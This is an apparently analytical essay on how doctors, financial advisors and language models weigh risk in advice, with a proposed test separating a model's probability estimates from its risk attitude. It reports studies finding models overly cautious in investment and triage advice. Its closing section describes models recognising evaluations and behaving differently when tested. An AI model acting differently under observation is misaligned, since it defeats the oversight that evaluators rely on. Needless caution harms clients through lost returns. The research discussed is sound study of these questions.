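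Risk attitude can't explain this difference, even though the doctors seem to be more cautious on the patient's behalf. The operations differ only for 4 patients in 100, who would die after one operation and live with a complication after the other. Anyone who would rather live with the complication than die should choose the operation with fewer deaths, whatever their attitude to risk. The doctors must have valued the outcomes differently when choosing for themselves than when advising a patient, perhaps because a colostomy seems worse when they imagine having it. A patient who asks "what would you do?" may therefore get an answer that the doctor wouldn't recommend.

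### Willingness and capacity in financial rules

Financial rules go further than *Montgomery* because they cover the recommendation itself. The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, requires firms to ask about a client's knowledge, finances and objectives, and to recommend only investments that fit the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. In the United States, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has also required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers, considering factors such as their age, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance.

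In these rules, risk tolerance means a client's willingness to take risk, which firms usually measure with a questionnaire. Decision analysts use the same term for a sum of money, R, which is a different quantity. Risk capacity is the client's ability to bear losses. Suppose two clients would both accept a 30% fall in a $50,000 investment. One has $1 million elsewhere, and the other needs the $50,000 for a house next year. They have the same risk tolerance, but only the first has the risk capacity for this investment.

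A client's capacity to absorb losses can justify taking less risk than the client wants, but it is a weak reason to take more. A rich client who hates losing money could absorb the losses from a crash but may still refuse to risk them. The advisor should make sure this client knows that inflation erodes the value of cash, and then respect the client's decision.

### Advisors who invest for clients as they invest for themselves

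*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) examines the records of more than 10,000 Canadian financial advisors and their 800,000 clients. The advisors took clients' stated risk tolerance into account. On average, the least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets, and the most tolerant held 80%.

Risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and other client characteristics together explained only 12% of the variation in how much risk clients took. Adding the advisor's identity raised this to 30%. Moving from an advisor at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th increased a client's share of risky assets by 20 percentage points.

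Advisors at least partly shape their clients' portfolios, though bold clients may also look for bold advisors. To test this, Foerster and colleagues followed clients who had to switch because their advisor had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved towards those of the new advisor's other clients. An earlier version of the paper (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) also compared clients' portfolios with the advisors' own. An advisor who held 10 percentage points more in risky assets had clients who held 2.5 points more, after accounting for the clients' characteristics.

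An advisor's portfolio reflects both a forecast and an attitude to risk, and portfolio records alone can't separate the two. Someone who holds a lot of shares may expect high returns or may not mind losses. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) provides evidence of mistaken forecasts. Most of the advisors it studied traded too often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds with their own money too, which suggests that they believed in what they were selling. Risk attitude also seems to matter. In an experiment reported in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024), professionals advised randomly assigned fictional investors, and their recommendations varied with their own risk aversion and income.

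### Models that rely on one answer

Language models have almost the opposite problem. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investments. They then fitted simple statistical models to find which facts about the clients best predicted the recommended portfolios. For most of the language models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. The weight was spread more evenly for the full-size GPT-5.4.

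Relying heavily on stated tolerance isn't wrong in itself, since clients should decide how much risk they are willing to take, but people don't state their tolerance consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take, on a four-level scale. In 2009, 41% gave a different answer than they had in 2007.

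The researchers described 800 of these households to seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They described each household twice, using its 2007 finances both times and changing only the answer about risk.

| What changed between the two prompts | Average change in the recommended share of stocks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 to 4.2 points |
| The person's 2007 answer became their 2009 answer | 10.5 to 16.3 points |
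| The same, counting only people who changed their answer | 24 to 35 points |

The ranges run from the steadiest model to the least steady. The prompts differed only in the client's answer, so these shifts come entirely from how the models turn an answer about risk into a portfolio, not from a changed view of the stock market.

How far should advice move? Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula from the theory of psychological tests to estimate a client's true attitude:

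estimate = m + λ(x − m)

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer, m is the answer predicted from facts such as age and wealth, ρ is the correlation between people's two answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that those facts predict. In the survey, ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, so λ is 0.33. If a client's answer rises by one level, the estimate of their attitude should rise by only a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

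That estimate treats every changed answer as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis surely changed some people's minds. If the answers were much more reliable than they appear, with ρ at 0.8, the models would have overreacted by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5. The benchmark also assumes that a model told to treat the answer as very reliable responds as it would to the client's true attitude.

Applying the formula through the prompt went badly. Warning the models that people's answers to the question are unreliable made most models' advice steadier, but it also raised the share of stocks in portfolios for clients who had refused all financial risk from 4% to 22%. Some of those clients really wanted no risk, and the warning led the models to override them.

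Asking the client about an inconsistent answer worked much better. In a scripted test, a client's answer differed by one level from their previous one, which moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. When the advisor asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the remaining change was only 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the models responded fully. Real clients will be less clear than the script, but an advisor can distinguish a mistake from a change of mind by asking one question, which no formula can do for an individual.

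### Age, wealth and the choice of model

Models' recommendations do depend somewhat on capacity. Bakshi and colleagues also described 100 households at every point on a scale from 0 (unwilling to take risks) to 10. At 10, the recommended share of stocks averaged 85% for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 or over. Wealth made little difference to how strongly the advice followed the rating. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for clients of any age or wealth.

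Different models can also give the same client very different portfolios. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) asked three models to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% shares for 1,000 client profiles, five times each. The last two columns are estimates for a single man with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years until he needs the money.

| Model | Clients who got the safest portfolio | Chance of the riskiest portfolio at age 45 | At age 28 |
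|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | About half | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 37% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 17% | 26% |

The researchers chose this man because he was a borderline case, so the models' recommendations for him differed more than usual. All three models agreed on 73% of the profiles. No model consistently recommended the most risk. Claude recommended the safest portfolio least often, but Gemini was the most likely to recommend the riskiest one to this client. Claude also recommended more risk for education savings than for retirement savings, while the other two recommended much less risk for education than for retirement.

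Each model usually repeated its recommendation, so chance explains little of the disagreement. But the study recorded only the chosen portfolio. Gemini's choice might reflect a higher estimate of 30-year returns from shares than GPT's, or less weight on the possible losses. A client would need to know which before correcting for it.

### Following a model's advice for life

Most of these tests use tidy profiles that no real client would write. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice about spending and investing. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. For each year, they drew a request from someone in similar circumstances, updated its figures, sent it to GPT-5.2, and had a second model convert the reply into dollar amounts. Simulated wages, job losses and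 market returns determined the simulated person's situation a year later.

The advice would move many people closer to what economists recommend. The survey's respondents held about 30% of their wealth in shares, and a third held none. Simulated people who followed the advice held about 65% in shares on average, with the proportion falling after age 45, and nearly all had saved more than $10,000 by age 30.

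Choukhmane and colleagues measured the caution in this advice by finding the preferences that would lead a rational saver to make similar choices. They found a relative risk aversion of 5.3, where 0 is risk-neutral. Someone with that level of risk aversion, which economists regard as moderate, would value an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000 a year the same as a certain $58,000. The results were almost the same for Gemini 3 Flash (5.1) and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra (5.3).

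An estimate like this could reflect pessimism as well as caution, because a model that predicted low returns from shares would also recommend fewer of them. When the researchers used a more detailed prompt that stated the expected returns, the estimate fell only to 4.7. Pessimism about returns therefore probably accounts for little of the apparent caution, although the new prompt differed in other ways too.

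The advice on saving was more extreme. A rational saver would follow it only if they cared more about spending next year than this year. Over 98% of the retirement withdrawals that GPT-5.2 recommended were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb. It also told people who lost their jobs to cut spending by about as much as their income had fallen, even when they had plenty of savings. A client who follows such advice gives up a lot of comfort for safety they may not need.

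### Whether models are more cautious than professionals

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared AI models with 190 advisors at private banks in Western Europe. For each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients, every advisor and model chose one of seven portfolios, numbered from safest to riskiest. The human advisors' average choice was 3.68. When the prompt contained no information about these advisors, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower.

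King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarizes a published study of nine models. Most were more cautious than the professionals, though some newer ones were bolder and one version of GPT-5.2 was very close to the professionals. After 20 years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 with the most cautious model and £230,700 with the average professional. A typical 1% annual fee would reduce the professional's figure to £190,300, almost eliminating the difference.

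A cautious client would accept a lower average return in exchange for safety, so a lower return alone doesn't show that the advice was bad. The stronger evidence is how little safety the clients got. In the 2025 draft, moving down one portfolio lowered returns by about 1.07 percentage points a year over ten years and changed volatility by only about 0.35 points. For an investor whose returns have a standard deviation of 10%, that trade makes sense only with a relative risk aversion of about 31, far above most estimates for real people. This conclusion depends on the researchers' market assumptions, so a model with a different forecast might give the same advice without being unusually cautious.

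The professionals are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's advice. They held 41% of their own money in shares, while their real clients held 28%, and those with riskier portfolios were more likely to recommend the riskiest options to the fictional clients. A model that matched their recommendations exactly would reproduce this tendency.

### Missed emergencies and needless visits

Medical triage directly tests how advice balances the risk of missed emergencies against that of needless referrals. Someone describes their symptoms, and the advisor says how soon they need care. Sending everyone to hospital would catch every emergency but waste many people's time and money, so a useful study has to count both errors.

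*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, but advised less urgent care than necessary in 52% of all emergency cases. In some of these, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed a hospital immediately. It also advised more care than necessary in roughly two-thirds of non-urgent cases.

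A bold advisor would miss emergencies but make few needless referrals, and a cautious one would do the reverse. This tool did badly on both, so changing its attitude to risk wouldn't be enough to fix it. It either failed to tell serious cases from minor ones or too often recommended a middle level of urgency. Advice to see a doctor in the next day or two is too late for someone whose breathing is failing and unnecessary for someone with a cold.

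Without the tool's probability estimates, a single error could come from a bad estimate or a bad threshold for acting. Suppose the tool advises a patient to wait when the chance of a life-threatening condition is 30%. It may have estimated the chance at only 1%, or it may have estimated it correctly but applied a threshold that was far too high. The triage task that Sun and colleagues gave to six models can separate these cases because it recorded both a danger rating and a decision.

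### Caution that protects the advisor

Defensive advice puts the advisor's protection ahead of the client's interests. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. The doctors were reporting their own behaviour during a malpractice insurance crisis, so the figure may not be typical.

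An advisor that counts its own blame and legal trouble can recommend care that leaves the patient worse off. Suppose a needless hospital visit does a patient 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 50. By the threshold formula, the patient should go to hospital if the chance of an emergency is above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. If the advisor adds 150 units for the blame and legal trouble it would face after missing an emergency, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 200), or about 0.5%. The advisor then sends a patient with a 1% risk to hospital, which leaves that patient worse off by about half a unit on average.

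Observers can't easily distinguish defensive advice from an honest overestimate of the danger or from respect for a cautious client. Foerster and colleagues found that advisors aged 60 or over put about 10 percentage points more of their clients' money into risky assets than the youngest advisors did. They suggest that advisors close to retirement worry less about their reputations. If so, some of the younger advisors' caution may be defensive. They also note that riskier funds pay higher commissions, so self-interest can make advice either more cautious or riskier.

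Developers have similar incentives. A family can sue over an emergency that a chatbot missed, and a journalist can write about it, but hardly anyone complains about an unnecessary trip to hospital. None of the studies of models shows that developers' fear of blame made the models cautious, and the caution could also come from cautious advice in their training text. The harm from this caution is easy to overlook. An investor who follows the most cautious model for 20 years and ends up with £41,600 less than they might have had will probably never find out.

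## Testing both kinds of calibration in one advisor

An advisor that recommends Treatment 1 could be risk-neutral and believe that Treatment 2 has a 12% chance of shortening the patient's life by 18 years, or it could be cautious and believe that the chance is 10%. Nobody can tell which from the recommendation alone. A researcher has to measure the advisor's probabilities and its risk attitude separately, then check whether together they explain its advice.

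### Why more recommendations may not be enough

Suppose the researcher lets the advisor judge the probability, and varies the certain loss from Treatment 1 until the recommendation changes. The advisor switches to Treatment 2 when the certain loss reaches 3 years. A risk-neutral advisor would switch at that point if it believed the chance of losing 18 years was one in six (16.7%). An advisor with the utility function −(years lost)^1.285 would do so if it believed the chance was 10%.

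Changing the 18 years doesn't separate the two advisors either. If utility is a power function with exponent k, a chance p of losing L years is as bad as a sure loss of

p^(1/k) × L

The choices therefore reveal only p^(1/k), which is one-sixth for both advisors, whatever L is.

Economists call this an identification problem. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) notes that many combinations of preferences and expectations can fit the same choices, and recommends asking people for their probabilities directly. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) found that simulated choices under uncertainty barely narrowed down the chooser's beliefs and utilities. Replacing some of these choices with gambles at known odds makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but narrowed the estimates by less than 1% at realistic sample sizes. Helzner leaves designing more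 informative gambles to later work, so a tester shouldn't expect much from known odds unless the questions are close to the points where clients differ.

### When a stated probability contains a risk attitude

Asking for a probability can bring the same problem back, because researchers often pay people for accuracy. Under one quadratic scoring rule, which turns the Brier score into money, someone who reports a probability r receives

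$100 − $100 × (1 − r)² if the event happens

$100 − $100 × r² if it does not

A report of 75% pays $93.75 or $43.75, while a report of 50% pays $75 for certain. Someone who believes 75% and maximizes expected utility, with a square-root utility function, chooses r to maximize

0.75 × √(100 − 100(1 − r)²) + 0.25 × √(100 − 100r²)

The best report is about 69%. It pays 36 cents less on average than the honest report, but raises the lower payment from $43.75 to $52.39. A researcher who assumed the reports were honest would call this person underconfident, since events reported at 69% would happen 75% of the time. The distortion is larger for small risks. The same person would report a 10% risk as about 17%, which is above a risk-neutral patient's threshold of 11.1%.

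*A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) shows how to correct such reports without assuming expected utility theory. *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) describes an early version of the method. Participants first report probabilities under the scoring rule, then choose among the same pairs of payments when the odds are known. If someone chooses the payments for a 70% report when the known chance is 80%, the researcher reads that person's other reports of 70% as a belief of 80%. The correction works whether the distortion comes from the utility curve or from how the person weights probabilities. Corrections in this experiment averaged only 3.6 percentage points, but each answer could earn at most about 56 US cents.

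Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating subjective probabilities*, instead estimate beliefs and risk attitudes together. In the working-paper version, Andersen and colleagues (2010) asked 140 students about the 2008 American presidential election a week before the vote, with up to $100 at stake. The students also made 45 choices between lotteries with known odds, which the researchers used to estimate their risk attitudes. The table gives the average report and the belief inferred from it under each theory. Under rank-dependent utility, as in Buchak's theory, people can weight probabilities unequally.

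| Event | Average report | Belief by expected utility | Belief by rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama wins | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Winner leads by at least 5 points | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads by at least 10 points | 28% | 18% | 5% |

Both the corrections and the choice of theory matter. A client who should act when the probability is above 10% would act on a belief of 18% but not on one of 5%, even though both beliefs come from the same reports.

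Human advisors can also be paid with a chance of winning a fixed prize. With only two possible prizes, a higher chance of the larger one is always better, so honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the person's risk attitude, as Sandroni and Shmaya explain. But the method can confuse people. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found error rates above 40% when they explained the incentives, even though the participants knew the true probability.

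### Whether the corrections apply to an unpaid model

A language model receives no money for its answers, so correcting its probabilities for a risk attitude inferred from its choices between gambles could add an error. If a model honestly reports 10% and a researcher assumes square-root utility under the scoring rule above, the correction lowers the probability to 4.6%. That would put the risk below 5.9%, the threshold above which the cautious patient should choose Treatment 1.

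Some developers reward models for accurate probabilities during training. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, and under a quadratic scoring rule honest reports get the highest average, so this training doesn't call for a correction either.

Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, found that people's unpaid reports were as accurate as paid ones, so the lack of payment isn't a reason to dismiss the numbers. But the paid reports better predicted people's own behaviour. That is worrying for an advisor, because a model might give a sensible probability when asked and use a different one in its advice.

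A model could also exaggerate a danger for reasons unrelated to payment, for example because it learned from cautious medical writing. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, note that utilities can affect a stated probability in ways other than through payments for the report. A researcher can still use Offerman and colleagues' basic idea, which is to give the model records with known frequencies, see what it reports, and reverse any regular distortion. This assumes that the model distorts a messy medical history in the same way as a clean record, which the researcher would need to check against outcomes.

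### A test in three parts

The following proposed test combines these methods and is not an established procedure. It measures the advisor's probabilities, then its response to a client's risk attitude, and finally any loss to the client from following its advice.

The researcher gives the model past cases with known outcomes, asks for the probability of each outcome under each option, and scores the answers for calibration and resolution. The model gives its recommendations in separate conversations, so that a probability it has just stated doesn't influence them. Some versions of each case describe a cautious client and others a bold one. The probabilities should stay the same across these versions, because a client's attitude to a gamble is usually not evidence about the odds.

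The researcher also has to check that the model acts on the probability it states. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) infers models' risk aversion by taking their stated chances of success as given. If a risk-neutral model stated a 10% chance of a bad outcome but acted as if it were 16.7%, that method would wrongly classify it as cautious. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides a check based on the principle that, once the researcher knows the model's true belief, its recommendation should provide no further information about the outcome. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance of a bad outcome under Treatment 2 for each of 1,000 patients with the same risk attitude and the same options. If 15% of those it steers to Treatment 1 would have had the bad outcome under Treatment 2, but only 5% of the others would have, its advice used information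 missing from its stated probability.

### Changing only the client

To test how the advisor responds to risk attitude, the researcher states the probability and the years at stake in the prompt and changes only the client. Each client says what sure loss would be as bad as a 10% chance of losing 18 years. The researcher uses that answer to calculate when the client should choose Treatment 1, a sure loss of 2 years. The last two columns use a power utility function and a power risk function.

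| Client | Sure loss as bad as the 10% gamble | Threshold by expected utility | Threshold by risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 year | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| Risk-neutral | 1.8 years | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Cautious | 3 years | 5.9% | 6.6% |

The theories give different answers for the cautious client when the risk is between 5.9% and 6.6%, so advice in that range shouldn't count as right or wrong. Outside the disputed ranges, the correct answer for all three clients is clearly Treatment 2 at a risk of 3% and Treatment 1 at 25%. At 9%, only the cautious client should choose Treatment 1, and at 14%, only the bold client should still choose Treatment 2.

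An advisor that ignored the client and compared averages would get 10 of these 12 recommendations right. The researcher should therefore make most of the questions about cases where clients need different advice, and report the results for those cases separately.

A model can fail this part even if it understands the instructions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told models how costly missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals were, then inferred the costs that best explained the models' decisions. The inferred cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but often fell short or went too far. For GPT-5 with extensive reasoning, 12.5% of the ratios moved in the wrong direction. Asking a model what costs it used was no substitute for testing it, because GPT-5's description matched only 58% of its decisions.

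### What the advice costs the client

In the last part, the model receives full cases without probabilities and recommends an option. The client's loss is

loss = (sure loss as bad as the recommended option) − (sure loss as bad as the best option)

with both terms calculated from the true probability and the client's own risk attitude. For real patients, the true probability has to be an estimate. For their two public datasets, Yamin and colleagues estimated it from groups of at least 300 similar patients.

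Suppose the model is advising the cautious client and the true risk is 10%. The model estimates 7%, compares averages, and recommends Treatment 2. To this client, Treatment 2 is as bad as a sure loss of 3 years, while Treatment 1 means losing 2, so the advice leaves the client the equivalent of 1 year worse off. A test that counted only average years would have recorded a gain of 0.2 years.

The model put the risk at 7% instead of 10% and used a threshold of 11.1% instead of the client's 5.9%. To find out which error caused the loss, the researcher corrects one at a time. The model still recommends Treatment 2 when only the risk is corrected, but it recommends Treatment 1 when only the threshold is corrected. The wrong risk attitude therefore caused the loss.

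The result depends on the numbers. In every row below, the model compares averages and recommends Treatment 2 to the cautious client, who should get Treatment 1.

| Stated risk | True risk | Client's loss | After correcting the probability | After correcting the risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10% | 1.0 year | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 |
| 4% | 15% | 2.1 years | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
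| 7% | 15% | 2.1 years | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 4% | 10% | 1.0 year | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |

Correcting either error removes the client's loss when the model estimates 7% and the true probability is 15%, but the client needs both corrections when the estimate is 4% and the true probability is 10%. To get a single figure for each error, a researcher can average the effect of correcting it first and the effect of correcting it second. In both of these cases, that assigns half the loss to each error.

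The closest published precedent always uses one order. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the model a loss function L and compare three actions: the model's own, â; the best one given its stated probability, a^p̂; and the best one given the true probability p*, which they call a*. They then split the loss in two:

belief loss = L(a^p̂, p*) − L(a*, p*)

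optimization residual = L(â, p*) − L(a^p̂, p*)

In the case with 4% and 10%, this method would count the whole year as belief loss, even though correcting only the belief wouldn't change the recommendation. The order matters less in their own test, because the loss function is part of the task and they don't try to estimate a separate risk attitude for the model.

Their results show why a test needs both measures. In simple problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had no loss, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. As the evidence became harder to interpret, these models' losses came mainly from wrong probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also did not always act on its probabilities. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, it chose the matching action only 87–90% of the time. A model can therefore give bad advice even when its probability and threshold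 are both right, and researchers should record that as a separate error.

Sun and colleagues also trained models on each skill. Rewarding accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve decisions, and rewarding good decisions improved them without improving the probabilities. A model rewarded only for its final recommendations could do well on familiar decisions but give clients the wrong odds.

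To correct one component at a time, a researcher can either calculate what the model would recommend, as above, or put the true probability in the prompt and ask again. Yamin and colleagues compared the two methods and found that asking again changed more than the probability. They predicted how much the true probability would reduce losses if the models' implied costs stayed the same, but the actual reductions had a slightly negative correlation with these predictions (−0.26). When they allowed for a change in the implied costs, the correlation rose to 0.75. With an explicit probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring a diagnosis had become worse. These models are no longer current, but the finding is a good reason to use both methods. If the results differ, the added probability has probably also changed how the model weighs the outcomes.

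### Controls

Every case should appear in several equivalent versions, because an effect of wording could be mistaken for a change in risk attitude. Yamin and colleagues used eight equivalent framings of each case in their work on training. For the two treatments, the versions could state years lost or years kept, give the chance of harm or the chance of avoiding it, and reverse the order of the options.

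The cases should also include small chances of disaster, because a model could choose perfectly between even-odds bets for companies with different risk tolerances and still get these wrong. Testing the response to a stated 0.5% risk requires no outcome data, whereas testing a forecast of a 1% risk takes about a thousand outcomes. Suppose a precaution costs a company $8,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million. A risk-neutral company should pay for it once the risk exceeds 0.8%, while one with a risk tolerance of $500,000 should pay once it exceeds about 0.25%. If the risk is 0.5%, the model should therefore advise the first company against the precaution and the second to pay for it.

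A test should vary the stakes in two ways. In one, every sum of money grows tenfold, including the client's risk tolerance, and the recommendation should stay the same. In the other, only the stakes grow, and the advice to the same client should become more cautious. A researcher needs both versions to distinguish a model that relates the stakes to the client's means from one that just reacts to large numbers.

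Some prompts should leave out the client's risk attitude, to check that the model asks about it or gives advice that depends on it. A model might learn to ask whenever a prompt looks short, so Yamin and colleagues replaced the missing information with irrelevant text. The test should do the same, for example by describing the client's hobbies. It should also include cases where no plausible risk attitude would change the advice, so asking would only delay it.

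Clients who contradict themselves also test whether the model asks questions only when it should. For example, the engineering firm's owner gave two answers that implied risk tolerances of about $36,000 and $123,000. The model should ask about the conflict if the owner is choosing between the profit share and the fixed fee, but not if the choice is between the profit share and turning the job down, because both answers then favour the share.

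### Whether a risk attitude can be correct

Outcomes can show that a forecast of 10% was too low, but not that a patient was wrong to give up 3 years to avoid a 10% risk. Helzner distinguishes two standards for judging choices: whether they match a list of correct answers and whether they are consistent with a stated theory. Helzner couldn't credibly produce such a list for a study of insurance claims because experts would disagree about what to choose. Testing for consistency doesn't require the list, but a perfectly consistent advisor can still recommend too much risk for its client.

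The researcher decides what an invented client wants, so there is a correct answer wherever the theories agree. Someone who thinks an advisor should follow a fixed standard, such as risk neutrality, can use the same test with that standard in place of the client's attitude.

Real clients are harder to assess because their answers can depend on how the question is asked. The best available standard is what the client still wants after seeing what each answer would mean for the decision. If that leaves a range, the researcher should calculate the loss at both ends. If the engineering firm's owner can't choose between the two answers, recommending the profit share could cost the equivalent of about $5,000, and recommending the fixed fee about $500. The fee is then the safer recommendation, even though neither answer is known to be the true one.

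### Models that recognize the test

A model may advise differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this could distort results in either direction, since a model might behave well for the examiners or behave badly because a simulation has no real consequences. A model that recognized the choice between the two treatments as a decision-theory exercise might compare averages, but give more cautious advice to a frightened patient.

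Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that not mentioning a test is not evidence that a model is unaware of it.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study of covert actions in which models misbehaved less when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. These findings are about safety tests, so they can't show whether recognising a test would make a model's advice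 bolder or more cautious.

More realistic cases should make the advisor less likely to recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 in handcrafted tests, simulated use and real use. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while the rates in handcrafted tests were much higher. Researchers could therefore build the full cases from real requests for advice, with permission, and change only what the client says about risk. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some high-stakes tasks may look like tests however realistic the setting is, because people don't yet give such tasks to models.

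Comparing two versions of the same request removes some of the distortion. If recognizing a test makes a model more cautious by the same amount with every client, the difference between its advice to bold and cautious clients may still be informative, though the thresholds will be wrong. The comparison fails if recognizing the test makes the model adapt more to clients' risk attitudes. To detect this, a developer could look at anonymized conversations in which clients mentioned their attitudes to risk. If the model's advice varied less with those attitudes than it did in the test, the test results would overstate how well it adapts to clients.
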